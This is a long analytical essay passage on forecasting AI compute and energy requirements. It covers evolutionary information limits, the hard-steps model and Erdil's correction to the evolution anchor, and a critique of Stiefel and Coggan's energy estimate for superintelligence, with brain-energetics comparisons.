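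The biological limit therefore doesn't apply to learning from text. A limit closer to it applies when a model practises on tasks and learns only whether it passed. Each result gives at most one bit on average, and much less if it is nearly certain beforehand. If the model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, the average attempt gives about a hundredth of a bit. When attempts take hours, the developer must run many in parallel for the model to learn much in a day. However, the model starts with what it learned from text, so it needs far fewer bits than a random network would.

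### Search with informed proposals

Programmers have long used genetic algorithms, which copy natural selection by combining and randomly altering candidate solutions and keeping the best. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) extended MacKay's models to help compare these algorithms with simpler searches that alter one candidate at a time. The bound from Hledík and colleagues also applies to genetic algorithms, whose use of resources depends mainly on the number of candidates tested. They add that very harsh selection brings quick gains but less improvement in the long run, because it removes the variety that later improvements need.

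AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps selection but replaces random changes with edits proposed by a language model, which reads some of the best programs so far and their scores. Software then tests the new programs and adds the promising ones to a database for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. In tests, it did worse without the evolutionary process and also with only a small language model, so selection and informed proposals both contributed.

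A search needs fewer tests when its proposals are better. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language model, while FunSearch, a similar system from 2023, used millions. In September 2025, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after testing about 150 programs.

Worden's example of a trait that needs 40 bits of design shows why this happens. Random changes would produce the whole trait about once in 2^40 (roughly a trillion) attempts. If a language model can supply 33 of the bits, selection has to supply only the other seven, which takes about 2^7, or 128, attempts. Each additional bit the model can't supply doubles the number of attempts, unless partial success also earns a higher score.

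Testing still adds only a limited amount of information. A few thousand tests that each show which of two programs is better give at most a few thousand bits, equivalent to a few hundred characters of text, though detailed scores can give more. AlphaEvolve can rewrite programs hundreds of lines long, so most of the information in its results must come from the language model and the starting program. The limit on what tests can add per generation matters most on problems where existing knowledge gives little guidance, because proposals are then nearly random and even a very capable model can make progress only as fast as test results arrive.

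### Tyler's case against a speed limit

Tim Tyler thinks Haldane, Worden and MacKay all describe an old-fashioned kind of evolution. People pass on knowledge through culture, test ideas without dying when the ideas are wrong, and can now edit genes directly. Even in nature, he argues, competition among sperm can change a species' genes without any animal dying or failing to breed. He adds that Worden's limit depends on how many offspring a species has, and that some species face enormous selection pressure.

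His point about enormous selection pressure is weaker than it seems, because the limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of offspring. For a pair of fish with four million eggs, the limit would be 21 bits per generation, compared with one bit for a couple with four children, and most of the eggs die for reasons unrelated to their genes. His point about culture is much stronger. It applies equally to AI models, which learn from human writing. Developers can also copy models without errors, so the models need no constant selection to preserve what they have gained.

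Tyler expects the real limit to be the number and type of experiments that can run at the same time, and he thinks the resources for these are so large that he sees no overall speed limit. His argument leaves out the time taken by experiments that must run in sequence because each depends on the last. Running more experiments at once doesn't shorten such a sequence. A new chip, for example, takes months to manufacture, and although a factory can make many experimental designs in one batch, none of them can use what engineers learn from testing that batch.

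## Whether evolution's success on Earth was luck

Nervous systems on Earth performed something like 10^41 FLOP, and human intelligence evolved once. That total is an upper bound on the computation needed to produce human-level intelligence only if the same amount would probably succeed again. Earth's history is weak evidence of this, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to observe the failure. Every species that studies its own origins will find that evolution succeeded, however unlikely this was.

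*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how this selection effect affects arguments from evolution to AI by comparing two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. If the second scenario is true, an engineer who reran evolution on one simulated Earth would almost certainly fail, and 10^41 FLOP would be far too low as an upper bound.

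### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman finds herself in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin fell.

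Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms on heads, but only one person in a hundred is on tails, so once she learns that she is in one of those rooms, she should think heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence favors hypotheses with more people in them. She should then think tails a hundred times as likely as heads before learning her room number, and the two equally likely afterward.

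The self-indication assumption counts overwhelmingly against Hard Intelligence, because far more planets would have people on them if intelligence evolved easily. Even evidence that favored Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would barely offset a factor of 10^1000 in the other direction. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to settling a factual question with so little evidence. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives an infinite population even the slightest chance must become certain of it. The assumption doesn't favor making intelligence as easy as possible, however, because if evolution were very fast, few planets would take 4.5 billion years to produce intelligence, as Earth did.

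Under the self-sampling assumption alone, human existence is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily or only by luck, because every evolved civilization would find that evolution had succeeded on its planet. Facts that weren't necessary for humans to exist can still be evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like the Earth or on all of them. Humans don't descend from anything that needed echolocation, so finding bats here makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

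### Crows, elephants and octopuses

Intelligent animals outside the human line provide evidence on whether evolution's success was luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be about as intelligent as non-human great apes.

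Humans could have evolved even if these animals had not become clever, so under the self-sampling assumption the animals are good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use without extraordinary luck. They provide much less evidence about how evolution produced the nervous system itself, which they all inherited from a shared ancestor. That ancestor may also have had some obscure advantage that made later brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many groups, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the groups' common ancestor already had.

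The animals also don't show that the remaining steps to human intelligence were easy. An octopus's brain may work in a way that can't develop much further, just as a program that plays chess better than any person may be useless for other tasks. In slides on the same subject, Shulman leaves three explanations open: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be hard, or the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend.

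The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following, as humans may have done by taking over the niche of the dominant tool user. If so, most civilizations would be alone on their planets even if their kind of intelligence evolved easily, and the absence of other living species at the human level would be little evidence that the final step was hard.

### The hard-steps model

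The timing of human evolution is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to evolve was roughly comparable to the Earth's habitable lifetime. He saw no reason why the time intelligence usually takes to evolve should match the life of the Sun. If it usually took much less time, intelligence should have appeared here long ago. Carter inferred that it usually takes much more, and that humans exist because the Earth was one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time.

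He explained the delay by hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting times are much longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as one "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a step has an average waiting time a, with the same chance of happening in every year. In a much shorter time T, its chance of happening is about T/a. For N hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing all of them is about:

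T^N / (N! × a1 × a2 × … × aN)

The factor N! (1 × 2 × … × N) appears because the steps must happen in one particular order. The chance of success rises in proportion to T^N, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

The model also predicts that, on planets that succeed, the dates of the N steps are distributed like N random points in the habitable period. The steps divide the period into N + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and the gaps have the same average length however difficult each step is. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to a burglar who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If one lock normally takes a million years, the burglar almost always fails, but in the rare hours when he succeeds, that lock takes no longer on average than one that normally takes ten hours. A letter in Inference quotes a paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie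 and colleagues as concluding that the expected times for the steps may exceed the Earth's lifetime by many orders of magnitude.

For the same reason, the early appearance of life on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily. According to *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), this single case is compatible with life's origin being either nearly certain or astronomically improbable.

Timing gives some information about the number of hard steps. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate that the Earth's habitable period lasts about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If the remaining time is typical of the gaps between hard steps, there were about four steps. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and if that is the typical gap instead, there were twelve or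 thirteen. They use six as a middle estimate and consider three to twelve plausible.

Shulman and Bostrom argue for fewer than eight steps, citing Hanson's calculation that with seven steps only 21% of successful planets would finish as early as the Earth did. All seven random points must fall in the first 80% of the period, which has a probability of 0.8^7, or 21%. This is weak evidence against seven steps, but the same calculation for a hundred steps gives a probability of about two in ten billion.

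### Erdil's correction

Ege Erdil bounded evolution's computation at 10^45 FLOP based on the Earth's energy supply, then used this model to estimate how much luck his bound did not account for. He based the chance that a planet succeeds on Hanson and colleagues' work on "loud" aliens, civilizations that expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy. Their model implies roughly one such civilization per 10^20 planets, so Erdil set the chance at 10^-20.

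If the chance of success rises as T^N, multiplying the time by 10^(20/N) multiplies the chance by 10^20, which makes success plausible. Erdil took N to be about 10, which gives a factor of 10^2, or 100. The factor is about 2,200 for Hanson's middle estimate of six steps and about five million for three steps. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude, though the formula gives nearly seven for three steps.

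The chance of 10^-20 may be too low for intelligence, since it applies only to civilizations that spread across space. If only one in ten thousand intelligent species spread, intelligence would arise on one planet in 10^16, and the factor for six steps would fall from 2,200 to about 460.

More seriously, the formula works only while the run is short compared with the waiting time for every step. Once the run is long enough for the easier steps to be nearly certain, extra time helps only with the others. If six steps were equally hard and the chance per planet were 10^-20, each would take an average of about 700 habitable periods and all six about 4,300, roughly twice Erdil's factor. If five of the steps instead took an average of ten habitable periods each, the sixth would have to take more than a trillion. Both histories would look the same in the fossil record, because hard steps leave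 similar gaps whatever their difficulty. Erdil's factor is therefore close to the lowest possible value for a given number of steps rather than a typical one.

### Many planets or one longer run

Erdil's factor is so much smaller than 10^20 because a longer run builds on the steps it has already completed, while separate planets cannot share their progress. John Schulman, an AI researcher, had replied to Erdil that running many independent computations and selecting one is much less useful than running a single computation for longer. With ten steps and a budget of a hundred Earth histories, running a hundred separate planets for one habitable period each raises the chance of success from 10^-20 to 10^-18. Running one planet for a hundred times as long uses the same amount of computation and has a reasonable chance of completing all ten steps.

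Cancer follows the same model, which researchers first applied to it in 1953. A human cancer typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell, and a body has about 3 × 10^13 cells. In the model, doubling the number of cells doubles the risk, and doubling the lifespan multiplies the risk by 64 if cancer requires six mutations.

Running separate copies of evolution in parallel is therefore a poor substitute for running one copy for longer. But an engineer, unlike nature, can copy a successful world. Suppose a thousand simulated worlds are all waiting for the same step. On average, the first success comes a thousand times sooner than it would in one world. If the engineer then copies that world over the other 999, all of them can start on the next step. Under the model's assumptions, this copying recovers the whole advantage of a longer run.

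This depends on noticing that a step has happened, which may be hard if its benefits appear only later. Parallel worlds also can't shorten a process that takes a fixed time, such as the build-up of oxygen in an atmosphere.

More time doesn't help with what Hanson calls try-once steps, which succeed or fail immediately and can't be retried. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the first nervous system to evolve fills every available niche and keeps out later designs. If that design can't develop into a human-level brain, the planet never produces one. The timing of evolution on planets that succeed can't be used to estimate how likely such a failure is. Only additional planets raise the chance of success, so the full factor of 10^20 could apply, unless an engineer can recognise the dead end and go back.

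### The step from apes to humans

Erdil also argued that no correction might be needed. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, but the human and chimpanzee lines separated only six or seven million years ago. He argued that if the abilities that matter for general intelligence arose since then, they arose too quickly to have involved a hard step. Ahuja and Schmidt accept that a forecaster can ignore the luck altogether if Hanson's model is right and the abilities are less than ten million years old.

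Shulman and Bostrom draw a more cautious conclusion, that at most one hard step has happened since the split. Two hard steps since then would have to be no more than six million years apart, and with six steps in 5.4 billion years, the chance that a particular gap is that short is about 0.7%. A single hard step doesn't require such a short gap, because the step itself can be quick and the wait for it began when animals were first in a position to take it, which may have been long before the split. If some mammal was in that position 100 million years ago, the gap was 100 million years, and the chance of a gap that short is about 11%.

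Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that language was one of two truly hard thresholds, along with the genetic code. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, so the two had to evolve together. The genetic code, for instance, contains the instructions for building the molecules that read it. They use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition. They present this as a conjecture and don't estimate how long it should take to cross either threshold.

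If they are right, the final stretch of human evolution included a hard step. That would matter for an attempt to evolve intelligence from simulated worms, which is what the evolution anchor assumes. It might not affect an engineer who trains a system on human writing, since people have already produced the language.

### A history without hard steps

Some Earth scientists doubt that any of the steps were hard. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them are fairly even, as the model predicts. But the paper offers other explanations for both facts.

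A transition may look unique because its other examples died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthesising bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long believed that this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, nobody would know about this second case. In other cases the first success may have blocked later ones, by taking the available resources or changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the oxygen-free conditions in which life began.

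Humans may have appeared late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. If this explains why humans appeared late, Carter's reason for expecting hard steps no longer holds.

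Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. They show that uniqueness and late arrival are weak evidence of improbability, but they do not show that intelligence was likely. Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that roughly three to nine hard steps explain most of the facts he lists about Earth's history. Astronomers may eventually find relevant evidence in the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen is common on old, Earth-like planets, the steps leading to it were probably not hard.

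Accepting only part of the criticism could make Erdil's correction larger. If long environmental delays explain some of the history, there are fewer hard steps. If the chance of success per planet stays at 10^-20, going from six hard steps to three raises the correction factor from 2,200 to five million. The correction shrinks only if the delays also make success much more likely.

### The size of the correction

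The next table applies Erdil's formula to Cotra's total. His own bound of 10^45 FLOP would rise by the same factors.

| Assumption | Factor | Orders of magnitude added | 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hard steps that an engineer must repeat | 1 | 0 | 10^41 |
| 12 equally hard steps | 46 | 1.7 | 5 × 10^42 |
| 10 equally hard steps | 100 | 2 | 10^43 |
| 6 equally hard steps | 2,200 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
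| 3 equally hard steps | 5 million | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 2 equally hard steps | 10^10 | 10 | 10^51 |
| Nearly all the difficulty in one step | Up to 10^20 | Up to 20 | Up to 10^61 |
| Chance per planet unknown | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Cotra's total starts with the first neurons, so luck in the origin of life or of complex cells doesn't affect it. If one of six equally hard steps came after the first neurons, that step would take about four trillion years on average. At 10^25 FLOP per second, nervous systems would perform about 10^45 FLOP in that time, which is not far from the table's figure for six steps. At the rates of progress Cotra assumed for hardware and software together, each extra order of magnitude takes about four years. Three to seven extra orders of magnitude would therefore delay the anchor's date by about 12 to 28 years if those rates lasted.

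Engineers might need less computation than evolution used, because they could avoid some of its inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom expected large savings but could not tell whether they would amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

The last row has no limit because, unlike the rows above it, it does not use Hanson's estimate of one civilization per 10^20 planets. That estimate assumes that humanity's date of arrival is typical of civilizations that go on to expand. Without that assumption, a sufficiently large universe would contain people even if the chance per planet were 10^-1000, and ten equally hard steps would then require a factor of 10^100. The self-indication assumption makes such a low chance very hard to believe. A forecaster who rejects the self-indication assumption can use crows and octopuses to argue that the later evolution of brains did not depend on unusual luck, but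 has no similar evidence for the first nervous systems, which evolved only once.

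## An equation for the energy demand of superintelligence

The evolution anchor and its corrections estimate how much computation would be enough to produce a human-level machine. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, argue instead that energy limits how capable machines can become. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, they estimate that a superintelligence running on present chips would need at least 800 times as much power as the United States can generate. They don't consider superintelligence impossible in principle, but expect it to need hardware that works much more like living tissue.

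### The four factors

Their equation multiplies four numbers:

power needed = power of one brain × inefficiency of computers × number of people to match × margin of superiority

The brain uses 12 watts. The inefficiency factor, 2.7 × 10^13, is how many times more power they think computers need than a brain for the same work. They match the machine against all 8 billion people because humans solve problems in groups, though they acknowledge that ten people together don't achieve exactly ten times as much as one. The margin is 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often imagine that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to apes. They also give a more optimistic version with only one person to match:

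12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 W

The first result is about 45 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For comparison, American power stations had a total capacity of 1.2 × 10^12 watts in 2022. Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to substitute their own values, but argue that any reasonable values would give a result orders of magnitude above the power use of a large industrial country.

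A preprint version, Stiefel and Coggan's *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses 8 million people instead of 8 billion because it assumes that about 1% of people plan and coordinate humanity's activities and that they spend a tenth of their lives doing so. This judgement changes the answer by a factor of a thousand.

### The Blue Brain simulation

The inefficiency factor comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to build a detailed digital model of the mouse brain. Its computer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The simulation used about 7.8 billion joules.

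Stiefel and Coggan scale this up by the number of neurons. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons as the simulation, and a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse brain, so the same simulation of a human brain would draw 2.7 billion watts, which they compare with the brain's 12 watts. They then multiply the power by 30,000 because the simulation ran about that many times slower than a living brain. This last step is sound, since keeping up with a real brain would take about 30,000 such computers, provided the work could be divided among them.

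The comparison with the brain contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, but the paper gives 9 × 10^8, which would be right for a brain that used 3 watts. With the correct number, the inefficiency factor is 6.75 × 10^12, and both results fall to a quarter of the published values. The one-person result becomes 2.4 × 10^14 watts, which is still 200 times American capacity.

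The correction also shows that the brain's power use does not affect the answer, because the inefficiency factor divides by 12 watts and the equation then multiplies by 12 watts. The answer is therefore the power needed to simulate one human brain in real time as Blue Brain would, 8.1 × 10^13 watts, multiplied by the number of people and the margin of superiority.

Stiefel and Coggan suggest that a machine might match the brain's performance without its precise biological detail, and that this might be a thousand times more efficient. They say this would reduce the energy problem but not solve it. The preprint includes this efficiency gain in its one-person estimate, but the published paper leaves it out. Applying the gain to the corrected result gives 240 gigawatts, a fifth of American capacity, so their own assumptions allow an answer below the power supply of a large country.

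### What the simulation measures

Stiefel and Coggan describe their factor as the efficiency of processors "running AI algorithms", but Blue Brain's computer was dedicated to simulation neuroscience, according to *Blue Brain 5*, a page from the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS). In Scientific Computing World's *HPE announces Blue Brain Project supercomputer*, the project's co-director Felix Schürmann says that modelling one neuron takes around 20,000 differential equations. Most of the energy therefore goes into calculating the electrical and chemical state of each cell from moment to moment.

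Each neuron in the Blue Brain simulation took up to 4 × 10^12 FLOP per second of simulated activity, based on the computing speed that Stiefel and Coggan give. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, about 400 million times the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Blue Brain's hardware was also about fifteen times less efficient than the Frontier supercomputer, but nearly all of the inefficiency factor comes from the amount of detail in the simulation.

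Stiefel and Coggan call their estimate a lower bound because the simulation leaves out many processes inside the cell. Adding those processes would increase the simulation's energy use and make computers look even less efficient, although the chips would be the same. The inefficiency factor depends on what neuroscientists choose to include, so it can't measure how well chips compute.

Reversing the test gives an equally extreme answer, because each system is inefficient when it has to imitate the other in detail. Suppose a person takes a minute to multiply two long numbers. The brain uses 720 joules in that time, whereas Frontier needs about 10^-11 joules for the same multiplication. By this measure, the computer is around 60 trillion times as efficient as the brain.

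A newer simulation at nearly the same scale gives a different factor. In November 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a model of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to GeekWire, the model divides each neuron into hundreds of connected compartments, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists Fugaku's power use as about 30 megawatts (30 million watts). If the simulation drew that much power, each simulated second used about a billion joules, an eighth of Blue Brain's figure.

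Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that the model has no plasticity, the ability of a brain to change its own connections. If the model were scaled up to a human brain in the same way as Blue Brain, it would draw about 10^13 watts and still be unable to learn a new word by changing its synapses, as people do.

### Whether equal intelligence needs equal complexity

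Stiefel and Coggan defend the comparison on the premise that a machine can equal a human mind only if it carries out computations of similar complexity in the same time. They offer the analogy of an ox and a car, which are very different but must do the same amount of work to pull a cart a given distance.

They agree that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's biology. But each neuron computes through changes in the shape of its molecules and the activity of its genes, as well as through electrical signals, and they argue that any substitute for a neuron would need an equally complex relationship between its inputs and outputs. They think clever programs can't avoid this requirement because they aren't robust, flexible or adaptable enough to be truly intelligent. They consider success at chess, navigating mazes or writing text too narrow to count, and claim that even building a footpath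 took more computational performance than any AI system had in 2023.

Friction and the length of the road determine the work needed to move the cart, but nobody has found a similar quantity that determines the computation needed for a mental task. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. An efficient program needs around 10,000 comparisons to produce the same sorted list as a person whose brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, performs nearly 4 × 10^18 FLOP in that hour.

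Sandberg was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had claimed in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10^13 watts. Krauss expected efficiency to double every three years and concluded that computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's power use. Sandberg calculated that Krauss's figure implied at least 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. He objected that choosing a number of operations and then calculating the energy they need "will give you any answer you want". He also noted that graphics chips could already recognise speech fairly well, a task that takes up only a small part of the brain, but surely more than the hundred-billionth that Krauss's figure would suggest.

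Simplifying a model of a neuron can greatly reduce the computation it needs. One standard model, which tracks the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate a millisecond of activity. A simpler one by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and, by his account, can reproduce the right firing behaviour. It is still unknown whether intelligence depends on the detail that the simpler model omits, so Stiefel and Coggan could be right that the simplest artificial neurons leave out something essential.

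Even if they are right, the power needed could be far below their estimate. Carlsmith's survey includes a detailed neural-network model of a neuron that keeps a complex relationship between the neuron's inputs and outputs. Replacing every neuron with this model would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. At Frontier's efficiency, that requires 12 gigawatts, about 1% of American generating capacity.

### Running the brain estimate on existing machines

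If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the power needed is modest. It is about 12 kilowatts at the 80 billion FLOP per joule that Stiefel and Coggan give for Frontier, but they use Frontier's theoretical peak speed. TOP500's *Frontier* page gives a measured speed of 1.102 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 21.1 megawatts for 2022, which raises the power needed to 19 kilowatts. At the efficiency of KAIROS, the University of Toulouse machine that led TOP500's Green500 ranking in June 2026 (2026), 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 14 kilowatts, as much as five or six electric kettles.

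These measurements use 64-bit numbers, but AI systems mostly use shorter ones, which take less energy to multiply. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022, has a listed peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and a power limit of 700 watts. A working computer also needs power for memory, networking and cooling, and programs rarely reach the peak speed, so sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s would realistically take a few kilowatts. That is hundreds of times what a brain uses but tens of billions of times less than the corrected 8.1 × 10^13 watts.

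The brain estimate itself is very uncertain. A 2008 roadmap cited in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for emulating a human brain, depending on how much biological detail is necessary. The next table shows how this affects the power needed at Frontier's peak efficiency, excluding the threefold margin of superiority.

| What the machine has to compute | FLOP/s per person | Power for one person | Power for 8 billion people |
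|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central brain estimate | 10^15 | 12 kilowatts | 10^14 W |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^17 | 1.2 megawatts | 10^16 W |
| A neural network for every neuron | 10^21 | 12 gigawatts | 10^20 W |
| As much detail as Blue Brain | 4 × 10^23 | 5,000 gigawatts | 4 × 10^22 W |
| Top of the 2008 roadmap's range | 10^30 | 10^19 W | 10^29 W |

The United States can generate enough power for a machine equal to one person in the first three rows, but not in the last two. If Carlsmith is right that the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s is less than 10%, then the chance that present power supplies rule out such a machine is also less than 10%.

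Matching everyone at once would take about 80 times American capacity, even by the smallest figure in the last column. But a machine could outperform humanity at science or strategy without reproducing everything that 8 billion brains do. Much brain activity goes into seeing, walking and keeping the body alive, and many people solve the same problems separately. Matching the preprint's 8 million people would take about 100 gigawatts at Frontier's efficiency, or 8% of American capacity.

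The power AI already uses is another check on the equation. By 2025, data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and about a quarter of that supported AI, which is very roughly 13 gigawatts on average. The corrected equation requires about 6,000 times as much for a machine as intelligent as one person. If the premise were right, all the world's AI systems together would have had less than a thousandth of one person's intelligence.

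Such a low figure is hard to reconcile with models that can write working software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. Stiefel and Coggan could answer that these achievements are still too narrow, because matching human intelligence requires the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation to new situations. By that standard, one could argue that no machine has matched a person yet, but that doesn't explain why machines should need thousands of times more power to do so, given what they can already do with the power they use now.

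### Energy and the pace of construction

Energy can limit how quickly AI grows, even though the equation doesn't establish a ceiling. Quartz reports growing concern about energy scarcity as companies pursue superintelligence. At KAIROS's efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre could perform about 70,000 times the brain's estimated computation, and several times more than that with chips designed for AI. Further growth requires more power stations, transmission lines and chips, which all take time to build.

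More efficient hardware would ease the limit, but progress on the standard benchmark has been slow. Sandberg cited a historical trend in which the energy needed for an operation halved every 1.57 years. At that rate, efficiency would have risen nearly sixfold between June 2022 and June 2026. KAIROS is only 40% more efficient than Frontier was in 2022, despite the slight advantage of being a much smaller machine. AI chips have gained more by using numbers with fewer bits, but designers can remove only so many bits before the numbers become useless.

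Energy is likely to constrain training more than running a finished system. The largest training run in 2025 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 3.5 × 10^14 joules on H100s at their listed peak. If idle chips, cooling and other equipment made the actual energy five times higher, a hundred-day run would draw about 200 megawatts. Training runs grew about 5,000-fold between 2019 and 2025. Another increase of that size, with the same efficiency and duration, would take 10^12 watts, most of American generating capacity.

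Such a run would perform 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP, short of the 10^31 that Cotra gave as her lowest median for training a brain-sized network. If the requirement is that high, developers can't reach it by repeating recent growth in computation with present chips, because the power supply would have to grow almost as fast. They would need better software, more efficient hardware, longer runs or many years of construction. If the requirement is only ten times the largest run of 2025, two gigawatts would be enough.

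## Wiring, heat and fuel supply in brains and chips

Stiefel and Coggan think computers waste too much energy to match a brain. Jacob Cannell argues that brains and chips are both close to the best that practical hardware can do. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he claims that no conventional learning machine could do much better than the brain on the same power. If he is right, machines can approach the brain's energy efficiency but can't greatly exceed it, so any given energy supply would limit their capability.

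Cannell inferred from this that if brains were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines matched them, or for much less time if the machines sped up the work. If brains are already near the limit, he expected engineers to have used up most of the possible gains by the time they build a human-level machine.

### Fuel, noise and space in the brain

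Neurons communicate through spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along fibres called axons. During a spike, charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane, and the neuron then uses ATP to pump them back. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2001 that a rodent neuron uses about 700 million molecules of ATP, or 6 × 10^-11 joules, to send one spike and pass it on to other cells. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the human cortex has only enough energy for its average neuron to fire about once every six seconds. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that communication uses 80% of the human cortex's energy.

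Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts the neurons in different species, found that a billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day in both rodents and primates, so the 86 billion neurons in a human brain use about 520 kilocalories a day. She and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo calculated in 2012 that a primate with a human's body and brain would have to spend more than nine hours a day eating if all its food were raw. A brain with ten times as many neurons would use about 5,200 kilocalories a day, roughly twice what a person eats. That is about 250 watts, a trivial amount of power for a machine and about a third of what one H100 chip can draw.

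Blood supplies the brain's fuel and removes its heat. About 750 millilitres flow through an adult's brain each minute, a seventh of what the heart pumps at rest. The brain's 20 watts of heat warm that blood by less than half a degree, while the brain takes about a third of the blood's oxygen. This suggests that the brain is closer to running short of fuel than to overheating.

Thinner axons would save space and energy, but they are noisier. A spike depends on ion channels, which are valves in the membrane that heat can open by accident. Laughlin explains that a channel with a stiffer spring would open by accident less often but take more energy to open. Neurons therefore use many loosely sprung channels, so that a few accidental openings don't matter. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because one channel opening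 by accident can then set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

Thicker axons carry signals faster but use more energy and space. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises the signal's speed by only about 40%. Doubling the speed would therefore take four times the width, four times the energy and sixteen times the cross-section. Larger brains devote a larger share of their volume to axons, but signals still take longer to cross them. Primates have partly avoided this problem because their neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain.

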